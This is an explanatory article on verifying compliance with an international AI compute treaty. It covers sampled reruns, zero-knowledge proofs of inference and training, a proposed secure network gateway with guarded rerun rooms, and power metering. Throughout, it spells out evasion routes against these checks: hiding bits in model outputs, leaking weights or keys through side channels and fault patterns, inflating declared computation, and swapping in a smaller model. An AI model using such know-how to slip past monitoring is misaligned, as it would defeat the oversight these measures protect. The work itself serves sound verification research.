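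The inputs are sensitive too, because many of them are users' conversations. A has to keep them until B decides which records to check. Baker and colleagues consider this storage a separate confidentiality concern, though they see several ways to reduce it.

Each additional rerun makes B more confident but may add to A's risk. B needs 459 reruns when 1% of A's records are false. If each rerun had an independent 0.1% chance of exposing the model, the chance of exposure across all 459 would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁵⁹, or about 37%.

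The damage also depends on how fast a hidden channel can carry data. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each is 8 × 10¹² bits long. Leaking it would take about 250 years at 1,000 bits per second, but 13 minutes through a network cable that carries 10 billion bits per second. A 10,000-character description of a new training method would get through the slower channel in 80 seconds. A room that leaks very slowly can therefore protect A's weights, but it may not protect ideas that can be described briefly.

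### Who brings the machine and who guards the walls

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, assumes that neither side trusts the other's hardware. B records hashes of the traffic to and from A's machines and later picks an output at random. A must then show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts this output well.

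A token to which the rerun assigns probability p contains −log₂ p bits of unexplained information. If p is 0.99 for every token, a million tokens contain about 14,500 unexplained bits, or less than 2 kilobytes. If p is 0.5, they contain a million bits. Those bits are the only way A can smuggle out the results of undeclared work. Small rounding differences between two chips add only a little to the total, so the rerun doesn't have to be bit-exact.

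The paper gives three ways to do the rerun without exposing A's secrets. A can repeat the work inside an enclosure that B controls, B can repeat it inside an enclosure that A controls, or A can supply a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical argument that the result is right. In the first two cases, one side would naturally supply the machine while the other guards the enclosure.

Suppose first that A brings its own GPUs into B's enclosure. B lets in only files that match the recorded hashes, and the machine has to predict y without receiving it. B doesn't need to trust the GPUs, because even a rigged one can't guess a long output it has never received. But a billion tokens of text take up only a few gigabytes, so A could hide every answer its data centre has produced in the machine's storage. The machine would have to be in the room before A produced those answers, or B would need a reliable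 way to wipe its storage. A's secrets stay on A's chips, though A has to worry about sensors in B's walls that pick up radio emissions or changes in power use.

B also can't tell which program A's machine ran. B could instead check for a property that inference naturally has and large training runs necessarily lack. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes such a property, with protocols to verify it without confidential information. Roughly, a chatbot's answer depends on a fixed model and a text of at most a few million tokens, while the weights from a large training run depend on trillions. If A's machine can reproduce each output from a small input with limited computation, A is probably not training a large model. This check would suit a treaty that bans large training runs, but not one that requires A to use the approved model M.

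If B instead brings its machine into A's enclosure, B knows which program the machine is running. The machine could be a set of Chinese CPUs with Cankaya's emulator, so a match would count as an independent rerun. But the machine reads A's weights, so A has to make sure it can't leak them. A could limit the output to a yes or a no at a fixed time, as in the warhead detectors. Each check would then reveal at most one bit, and any false no used to leak information would amount to an accusation that A cheated, which A would want to investigate.

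Even so, 459 checks could reveal 459 bits, which is enough for a 256-bit encryption key. If B had earlier copied A's encrypted files, it could then read them. Cankaya rules this out in his working paper by requiring that confidential data never leave the monitored facility, "not even in encrypted form". Cankaya and colleagues would send the challenged data to a privacy-preserving verification facility, which would have to be on the same site under that rule.

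A would probably destroy B's machine after the rerun. Until then, A could tamper with it. B could load its own signing key onto the machine to authenticate the answers, but TEE.fail showed how cheaply someone with physical access can steal keys. B's inspectors would therefore have to seal the machine or stay with it.

Scher and Thiergart propose a mutually trusted data centre, one that all parties are confident won't leak sensitive information about the work it repeats. It would serve both states at once. B would also need confidence in its results, so both states would have to trust the same chips, a requirement the two enclosures are designed to avoid. A neutral country could own and guard the building, but one side might still suspect the chips' supplier. Scher and Thiergart list these data centres among the projects that have to start early, and say that most of the methods they cover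 need years of research and development first. They add that physical inspections can often make up for missing technology. This favours putting B's machine in A's enclosure, because that option relies heavily on guards and inspectors.

The table compares the four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who supplies the machine | Who guards the walls | What each side sees | What a failure costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
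| A reruns in B's enclosure | A | B | A sees everything. B sees hashes and a score | B accepts a false declaration, or its sensors pick up A's secrets |
| B reruns in A's enclosure | B | A | B's machine reads everything, but B's staff see only a yes or no | A loses its secrets for good, or tampers with the machine and deceives B |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A to make the proof, B to check it | Nobody needs to | A sees everything. B sees hashes and the proof | B accepts a false declaration |
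| Mutually trusted data centre | A supplier that both trust | Both, or a neutral host | The machines read everything, but both sides see only the agreed result | Leaked secrets, false results or both, for every laboratory that uses it |

The zero-knowledge proof seems least likely to leak the weights, since they never leave A's own machines. A rerun on B's machine inside A's enclosure gives B the most direct evidence, but A has the most to lose if the enclosure fails.

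### Where attestation comes back in

The two states could rely on protection inside the chip instead of guarding a physical enclosure. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers verifiable confidential computing, physical enclosures of different sizes, and checks of hardware and code by both states together. Scher and Thiergart suggest confidential computing for testing a rival's model, so that only code approved by both sides can run and neither side sees the other's data. But they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

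Confidential computing needs attestation, so it can bring back the vendor problem, depending on who relies on the signed report. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) mentions a system that records hashes while a model is being fine-tuned (trained further for a particular purpose) and later reruns random pieces of the work in trusted hardware, which slows the training by 11–36%. If B accepts the result because the trusted hardware signed it, anyone who can forge the vendor's certificates can also forge the rerun, so B gains very little over attesting the original work.

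The attestation might instead serve only to reassure A that the checking machine won't leak its secrets. A would then have to trust the vendor, and a Chinese laboratory under American inspection could hardly trust Nvidia. An American laboratory might, but if China used Nvidia GPUs for the check, its rerun would no longer be independent. Ordinary CPUs on A's premises avoid both problems, but the rerun is slower and requires more guards.

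### What a zero-knowledge proof proves

With a zero-knowledge proof, A can convince B that the committed model M turned x into y without revealing anything else about M. A first rewrites the calculation as a large set of equations in whole numbers modulo a prime (the numbers wrap around to zero when they reach the prime). A then commits to the weights and intermediate results, and proves each step by showing that the committed numbers satisfy the equations.

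Most of these equations describe matrix multiplication, in which each result is a long sum. Suppose A claims that a sum of 2²⁰ terms, about a million, equals v. In a method called sumcheck, A and B go through 20 short rounds, each halving the number of terms. In each round, A sends a short polynomial that is supposed to summarise the remaining terms, and B replies with a random number. If the original sum was false, A has to send a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, and B picks its point from as many as 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, so there is almost no chance that the false polynomial matches the true one at that point. At the end, B checks only one value against A's commitment. For operations that aren't sums, such as exponentials, A proves that each input and output appear together in an agreed table.

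B does these checks on its own computer, in seconds or less. It doesn't matter who made A's chips, because a dishonest chip has no better chance than an honest one of making a false equation pass the checks. B relies instead on mathematical assumptions, for example that A can't open one commitment to two different values. A's secrecy depends on the random numbers it uses to mask its data, so a rigged generator such as Dual EC could expose the model.

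B also has to trust the program that turns the model into equations and checks them. Xia and colleagues found that in a public version of one prover, zkLLM, they could change the model's weights and the proof would still pass, because the code didn't tie the weights to the claim. The fault was in the software rather than the mathematics, but A could have used it to substitute another model. Because the software is public, each state can look for such faults and fix its own copy without the other's permission.

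### The price of a sampled proof

Proofs used to be practical only for very small models. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang write in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that an early system, ZKML, took about an hour to prove one calculation by a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights. zkLLM's developers later reported taking 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a calculation by a model with 13 billion weights on 2,048 tokens.

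In their own tests of zkLLM, Xia and colleagues needed 47.8 seconds to prove one layer of a model with 7 billion weights, again with 2,048 tokens. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25 minutes. They report that proving is 249 times slower than the ordinary calculation, but they appear to have compared the time to prove one layer with the time to run the whole model. The ratio implies an ordinary time of 0.19 seconds, which is about right for 32 layers on an A100 and far too long for one. Proving the whole model would then be about 8,000 times slower than running it.

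The start-up Attestable claimed a much lower computing overhead in August 2026, saying it can prove 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion weights, on a single H100. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable did not name its proof system or publish anything outsiders could use to repeat the test. The company calls these alpha results, and they cover texts of up to 16,000 tokens.

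Even an 8,000-fold slowdown may be practical, because A must prove only the records that B picks. The next table applies the three figures to 459 records of 6,000 tokens, or about 2.75 million tokens. The last column assumes that the work of proving rises in proportion to the number of weights.

| Basis | Model tested | Seconds per token | 459 records on one GPU | The same for 100 billion weights |
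|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM's developers | 13 billion weights | 0.39 | 12.5 days | 96 days |
| Xia and colleagues | 7 billion weights | 0.75 | 24 days | 340 days |
| Attestable's claim | 31 billion weights | 0.019 | 14 hours | 2 days |

By Xia and colleagues' figures, A could prove the whole sample in a day with about 340 A100s, or 3.4% of a data centre with 10,000 such GPUs. If only 0.1% of the records are false, A would need to produce 4,603 proofs, which would occupy about a third of the data centre for a day. B could spread the proofs over several weeks if the violations it worries about last that long.

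These estimates are rough. The computation needed to relate tokens to one another grows faster than the length of the text, so records of 6,000 tokens will take more computation per token than the tests did. Memory may also run out, since Xia and colleagues couldn't prove one step of fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight model on a GPU with 40 gigabytes, though it worked with 80. Still, the amount of computation looks acceptable for a few hundred records, even without Attestable's claim. The common judgement that zero-knowledge proofs take far too much computation seems to be about proving everything.

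Even a valid proof may not confirm the answer A actually gave, because current provers use whole-number versions of models, while most laboratories run theirs in floating point. The two versions can give different answers. A could run the whole-number version in everyday use, but it would have to accept any loss of quality.

A could also choose weights that make a seemingly large model equivalent to a much smaller one. Xia and colleagues warn that the proof would still pass verification. A could then compute the declared answers with the smaller model and use the spare GPU time for secret work. Baker and colleagues describe similar ways to inflate declared computing. In the one they consider hardest to counter, A declares code that includes useless calculations but never runs those calculations. This matters most if B uses the declared work to account for the GPUs' time.

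### Proofs for training

Training takes much longer to prove. Xia and colleagues needed 253 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step on 2,048 tokens for a model with 7 billion weights, about 11,000 times longer than the step itself. Their fine-tuning method adjusts only a small set of added weights, while a step in a large training run adjusts all the weights and may use several million tokens. Even if the proving time per token stayed the same, proving one step with 4 million tokens would occupy an A100 for nearly six days.

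Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only small random parts of a step. A would hash intermediate results during training, and a separate device would hash the traffic between servers. If B challenged a step, A would repeat it on its own GPUs, then prove that randomly chosen numbers match the hashes and that the arithmetic connecting them is correct. The proof would cover the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, so A wouldn't need a whole-number version of the model.

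They estimate that this would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million training run, mostly to make the results repeatable. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate of about 500,000 times the cost of training. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the lower one leaves out the cost of making the proofs, and it is for a system that nobody has built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. Leading developers make heavy use of mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts, but the design doesn't yet cover either.

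The device that hashes the traffic could be a passive tap that B's inspectors install, or a network card that attests its own firmware. The card would be easier to add to existing data centres, but B would again depend on a vendor's key, and Nvidia is itself a major maker of such cards. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept the card for early use but consider physical taps necessary against well-resourced adversaries. Neither device can capture the traffic between GPUs inside a server. They discuss a trusted execution environment on the GPU as one option for that traffic, but it would require B to trust the GPU's vendor.

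## A monitoring design with no chip that both sides must trust

A rerun can't reveal work that A hasn't declared, so B also needs a record of everything that enters and leaves the data centre. A must not be able to edit this record, and the record must not reveal A's secrets.

In April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues published a design for such a record, which they call a secure gateway device. In June, Cankaya's working paper combined the gateway with reruns in a guarded room. In the combined design, the only chips each state needs to trust are its own, but both states also have to trust some simple optical parts and the guards.

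### One request on its way through the gateway

Suppose somebody sends a question to a chatbot in A's data centre. The question travels as packets, small pieces of data that each have a header with addresses and other delivery information. A computer at the edge of the data centre decrypts the packets. The gateway sits just behind that computer, and both the question and the answer pass through it.

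Inside the gateway, a device that B relies on computes one hash for each group of packets. It has no information about where one conversation ends and the next begins. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each group contains 150 packets, and two users get answers of 120 and 70 packets. If the answers leave one after the other, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 packets of the second. A keeps the data and an index of what each hash covers, because B may ask about it later.

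The hashes go to B through an optical fibre. On the way, a passive splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together, sends part of the light to A. A computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and confirms that B is receiving nothing else. Both sides store the hashes and their arrival times. The device doesn't add timestamps, because nobody could check the last digits of a very precise timestamp, and those digits might carry a hidden message.

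A may still worry that B's device hides information in the timing or colour of the light. The signal therefore passes through A's equipment, which converts it to electricity and back to light, then sends the hashes on at times B's device doesn't control. A second splitter returns a copy to B's device, so B can confirm that A hasn't changed the hashes.

Each hash has to cover a group of packets large enough that B can't guess the contents. If a hash covered only one token of an answer, B could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip could recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. Hashing 100 packets at a time removes the problem.

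### Random numbers that neither side controls

Some numbers in a packet's header must be unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them might take over the connection. But if A chose them freely, it could use them to send out the results of undeclared work. The gateway therefore overwrites them with random numbers that A and B generate together.

Each side picks a random string of bits and gives the other side the string's hash. After both hashes are exchanged, they reveal the strings and combine them, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If A picked 1011 and B picked 0110, the result is 1101. Real strings would be much longer, so that nobody could guess them from the hashes. The result is random if at least one side picked at random, and the hashes stop either side from changing its string after seeing the other's. A side that dislikes the result could still refuse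 to reveal its string, so an agreement should count refusals as faults.

The two sides prepare these numbers in advance and use them in a fixed order, so the procedure doesn't delay the traffic. Both can watch the outgoing packets through splitters and check that the gateway used the right numbers. The gateway also sends the packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries as little information as possible.

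### Three machines that have to agree

Later, B picks one of the stored hashes at random and sends its choice to a guarded room on A's site. The link is one-way because only B's end has a laser and only the other end has a light detector. A then supplies the model, the run's settings and the data that produced the hash.

The room contains at least three small groups of computers. A trusts one, B trusts another and a third party trusts the third. Each group checks the data against the hash, repeats the computation and checks whether it followed the agreed rules, for example by using an approved model. The groups have to reproduce A's rounding exactly, or their results would differ even if no machine had been tampered with. A result leaves the room only if every group produces it, and splitters send it to both states. If nothing is wrong, the result can be as short as the hash that B asked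 about.

The only machine each state needs to trust is its own. If A compromised every machine except B's, the others could report a false match, but B's machine would report a different result, so no match would leave the room. If B compromised every machine except A's and tried to send out part of the model, A's machine wouldn't produce the same output, so that output wouldn't leave either. A also needs walls that block radio signals, since a compromised machine might try to bypass the comparison and transmit data.

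The argument works with two machines. If they disagree, a third gives investigators a clue about which one is wrong, although the clue is weak if the third machine comes from an ally of one side. The third machine also gives each state some protection if its own machine turns out to be flawed.

| Part | Who relies on it | What protects the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Hashing device | B | A recomputes the hashes and sees everything the device sends |
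| Equipment that resends the hashes | A | B compares the hashes before and after |
| Part that overwrites packet headers | Both | Each side can check the numbers it writes |
| Each state's machine in the room | The state that chose it | No result leaves unless the other machines agree |
| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both inspect them |

### A small device in charge of a fast one

B may be unable to build a machine that is both trustworthy and fast enough to run a large AI model. Cankaya therefore divides the machine into two parts. The "instructor" is a small device, simple enough to check thoroughly, and the "executor" is an ordinary AI accelerator that B doesn't have to trust.

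The instructor gives the executor the model, the input and the settings, but not the output that A declared. The executor returns its own result, and the instructor compares it with the declared output. Even a dishonest executor has to do the computation to get a match, because it doesn't have the declared output to copy.

China could then use Nvidia GPUs to check an American laboratory, which is much faster than emulation on CPUs. But hiding the declared output doesn't protect China from a fault shared by A's GPUs and the executor, so China would still have to repeat a random sample of the checks on its own CPUs and leave only the rest to the GPUs.

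Cankaya's closest precedent for the instructor is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" repeats a processor's arithmetic before letting any output leave. The prototype took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough that a mathematical proof of its correctness seems feasible. However, TrustGuard relies on a single trusted sentry and checks an ordinary processor rather than a cluster running an AI model.

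### Looking for undeclared work in the traffic

A can still do undeclared work, but whenever B picks a group of outgoing packets, A has to show that declared work produced them. A secretly trained model would be of little use, because its weights would be hard to send out unnoticed, and if A used it to answer customers, a rerun with the declared model would give different answers.

How much A could still hide depends on how exact the reruns are. If they tolerate small rounding differences, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that each token of output could carry about 0.1 bits of hidden information. For 200,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens per second, this adds up to

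200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is a worst case, in which the data centre runs at full capacity and A controls every answer. But it is far larger than any other leak that they expect to remain in the gateway's traffic. Bit-exact reruns would close most of it, so they matter for completeness as well as for accuracy.

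It would still be hard to stop small results from leaking out. Cankaya thinks it is much more realistic to keep physical leaks below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. At that rate, a large model's weights would take too long to leak to be useful, but a short description of a new training method could still get out. The design is therefore better suited to a ban on secretly training or using large models than to a ban on research. It also doesn't limit hidden information going into the data centre, a problem Cankaya and colleagues leave to future work.

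B can also compare the declared work with how much work the machines could have done. If reruns show that the declared work kept the GPUs busy nearly all the time, little time was left for anything else, unless A inflated the amount of computation it declared.

In an optional check of memory, B fills a group of servers with random data and then asks for random pieces of it back. A can answer quickly only if it has kept the data, which means the memory storing it can't hold anything else. Cankaya estimates that this takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred accelerators, and hours for their disks. He knows of no demonstration that a network probe can distinguish a reply sent by the right server from one sent by its neighbour.

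A training run spread over several data centres is harder to monitor because the links between them carry too much data to record cheaply. In reply to a reader, Cankaya suggested monitoring each site separately and sampling the links at random, so that A can't predict which link B will check or when.

### How little a power meter adds

B could install a power meter in addition to the gateway. Kimpson and colleagues describe what the meter sees as

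P = rF + P₀,

where P is the power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy per operation and P₀ is the background power for cooling, idle circuits and the like. B sees only P. If r and P₀ were fixed, B could calculate F. But on an A100, r varied from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules, about 25-fold, even though the chip was always multiplying matrices. The number format caused most of the variation, and the data being multiplied caused up to about a factor of two. The same meter reading can therefore fit very different amounts of work.

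B can narrow the range by learning more about the machine. Each row of the next table adds a condition to those above it, and the last column gives the most hidden work B can't rule out, as a fraction of the machine's declared capacity.

| What B knows or assumes besides the power reading | Hidden work it can't exclude |
|---|---|
| The declared work really ran, in the declared number format | 1.16 |
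| A rerun has measured the energy that the declared work needs, and B knows the chip's clock speed | 0.34 |
| Any hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two AI calculations that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The background power is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 |

The rerun brings the biggest improvement, but only if B knows the clock speed. Otherwise the figure stays at about 1, and Kimpson and colleagues say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use. The last two rows depend on assumptions that the meter can't confirm.

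Even 0.059 is a lot for a large data centre. In Gloria Z's example of 10,000 GPUs, secretly using 5.9% of them instead of 1% would cut the time needed to reach the draft treaty's threshold from about 100 days to about 20. This assumes the figure for one chip holds for a whole data centre, which Kimpson and colleagues don't claim. They tested only A100s and used the chip's own energy counter. A meter on the power cable would also measure cooling and losses in the power supply, which would widen the range.

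A meter could still reveal that a supposedly idle data centre was running at full load, but it can't show that a busy one is doing only what its owner declared.

### Guards, glass and suppliers

The traffic record is complete only if all data entering or leaving passes through the gateway. Cankaya assumes that inspectors continuously monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters and every device they touch. Sensors would monitor for suspicious radio signals and sounds. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* adds cheap enclosures, jamming and unannounced inspections of the hardware.

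Some of this looks achievable. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proven technology is enough to build data centres with strict internal partitions and one-way links that protect AI models from foreign states. But the owner of such a data centre wants the protection to work, whereas under a treaty the owner may be the one trying to get something out. B also needs people and sensors inside A's most valuable buildings for as long as the agreement lasts.

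The guarded room needs stricter protection than the rest of the site. B may tolerate a slow leak from A's servers, but B's machine in the room reads A's model, so A has to worry about leaking even a single bit. The room may contain only three racks, which makes it easier to guard. Cankaya leaves open whether each data centre should have its own room or several should share one. Separate rooms give A more places to guard, but sharing one requires moving secret data between sites.

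The optical parts are the easiest to accept. A fused splitter is just glass, with no circuits that could contain a backdoor. Either side can examine it under a microscope, or replace it at any time and take the original to a laboratory. Splitters are less certain to work on the fastest links inside a data centre, which B might want to monitor as a second layer of defence. The engineering company Amodo Design is investigating this.

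Each state also needs a supplier it trusts. Cankaya and colleagues recommend field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A saboteur at the factory would struggle to target a circuit the buyer hasn't designed yet. However, their estimates use two FPGA families, Virtex and Kintex, both from the American company AMD. China has its own FPGA makers, such as Gowin and Anlogic, but someone would have to test whether their chips can hash traffic fast enough.

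Cankaya's timetable of weeks or months is realistic only for states that already have small chips they trust, perhaps from military networks, because securing a chip's supply chain takes years. The three machines in the room need different suppliers and mostly different software, because a fault common to all three would go unnoticed.

### When the machines disagree

Cankaya distinguishes three ways a check can fail. If A can't produce data that matches the hash, A has failed the check. If the rerun gives a different output from the one A declared, either the declaration was false or something malfunctioned, and the two sides have to investigate. If the machines in the room disagree with one another, no result leaves the room, and the two sides also have to investigate. He leaves the rules for investigations open because they are partly political.

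Statistics could settle some of these cases. Suppose testing has shown that hardware errors spoil one record in 10,000. Then 459 checks of an honest laboratory have about a 4.5% chance of finding at least one mismatch, which is too high to treat a single mismatch as proof of cheating. If B finds one, it could check 4,590 more records. It should find about 0.5 mismatches if A is honest and about 46 if 1% of the records are false. These numbers are illustrative, and the method can't detect cheating that is as rare as hardware errors.

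It is harder to decide whether somebody used an approved model for a forbidden purpose. Cankaya suggests having AI "inspector agents" read and judge the sampled conversations inside the room. Several readers of his working paper objected that such agents would raise many false alarms, and that B might learn to ignore them. One added that the detector determines the false alarm rate, so no procedure for investigating alarms can fully make up for a bad detector. The objection is persuasive for rules about how models are used, but much weaker for rules about which models may run, because there the machines only have to compare hashes and outputs.

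False alarms can also leak information. B could design its machine to cause a disagreement, and B would notice that no result came out. Cankaya counts one bit per fault and wants the two sides to agree on a maximum number of faults. If each of the three machines malfunctions once in 1,000 checks, an honest audit of 459 records would average about 1.4 faults, so a limit of five seems reasonable.

But B also sees which checks failed, which can leak more than one bit per fault. There are about 168 billion ways to choose up to five checks out of 459, so each audit could leak about 37 bits. That is far below the 459 bits that could leak without a limit, but seven audits could still reveal a 256-bit encryption key. If the room reported only the total number of faults at the end of each audit, less than 3 bits would leak, but B would need another way to find out which records to investigate.

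### Estimated costs and existing parts

The designers made the cost estimates themselves. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that monitoring a data centre's external links would have an upfront cost of less than 0.01% of the cost of the data centre. Monitoring traffic inside the data centre would be harder. According to *Suppressing Side Channels*, the materials for enclosures, sensors and jamming would cost less than 1% of what the monitored computers cost. Guards and inspectors would be an additional yearly cost.

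Cankaya and colleagues also estimate the storage needed for a data centre with 100,000 GPUs. If every token leaves in its own packet with about 200 bytes of packaging, A has to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. B's hashes would take another 200 petabytes. They consider this a pessimistic upper limit, and expect that sending several tokens together and compressing the data could reduce it by several orders of magnitude.

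Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial FPGA devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, and military networks use FPGAs to filter theirs. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that cleans packet headers and timing at high speed, though it uses a reprogrammed network switch rather than a fixed circuit. Cankaya's emulator can repeat a small model's computation exactly, and Amodo has begun experimenting with wiping memory. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports that Amodo has also prototyped a simpler alternative to traffic records, a limit on how fast servers can exchange data, so that they can run models but not train them.

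The complete gateway exists only as a design and a Python simulation that handled about 39 million bits per second. Outgoing traffic in the storage example is about 8,000 times as fast, though Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a single FPGA costing about $4,000 could hash that traffic. Nobody has reported building the guarded room with its three independent machines, and the rule for disagreements hasn't been written. *If you can't trust then verify*, a forum post explaining the system, mentions that Cankaya asked its author to stress that the system is a proposal and that many pieces need extensive work.

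Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers would need a few months to build a demonstration device, and that the parts would cost much less than the team's time. The demonstration could consist of one AI server, one gateway and one server for the reruns. They say that scaling it up would mostly mean adding more of the same hardware, and that the main difficulties would then be physical security and finding weaknesses before an attacker does.
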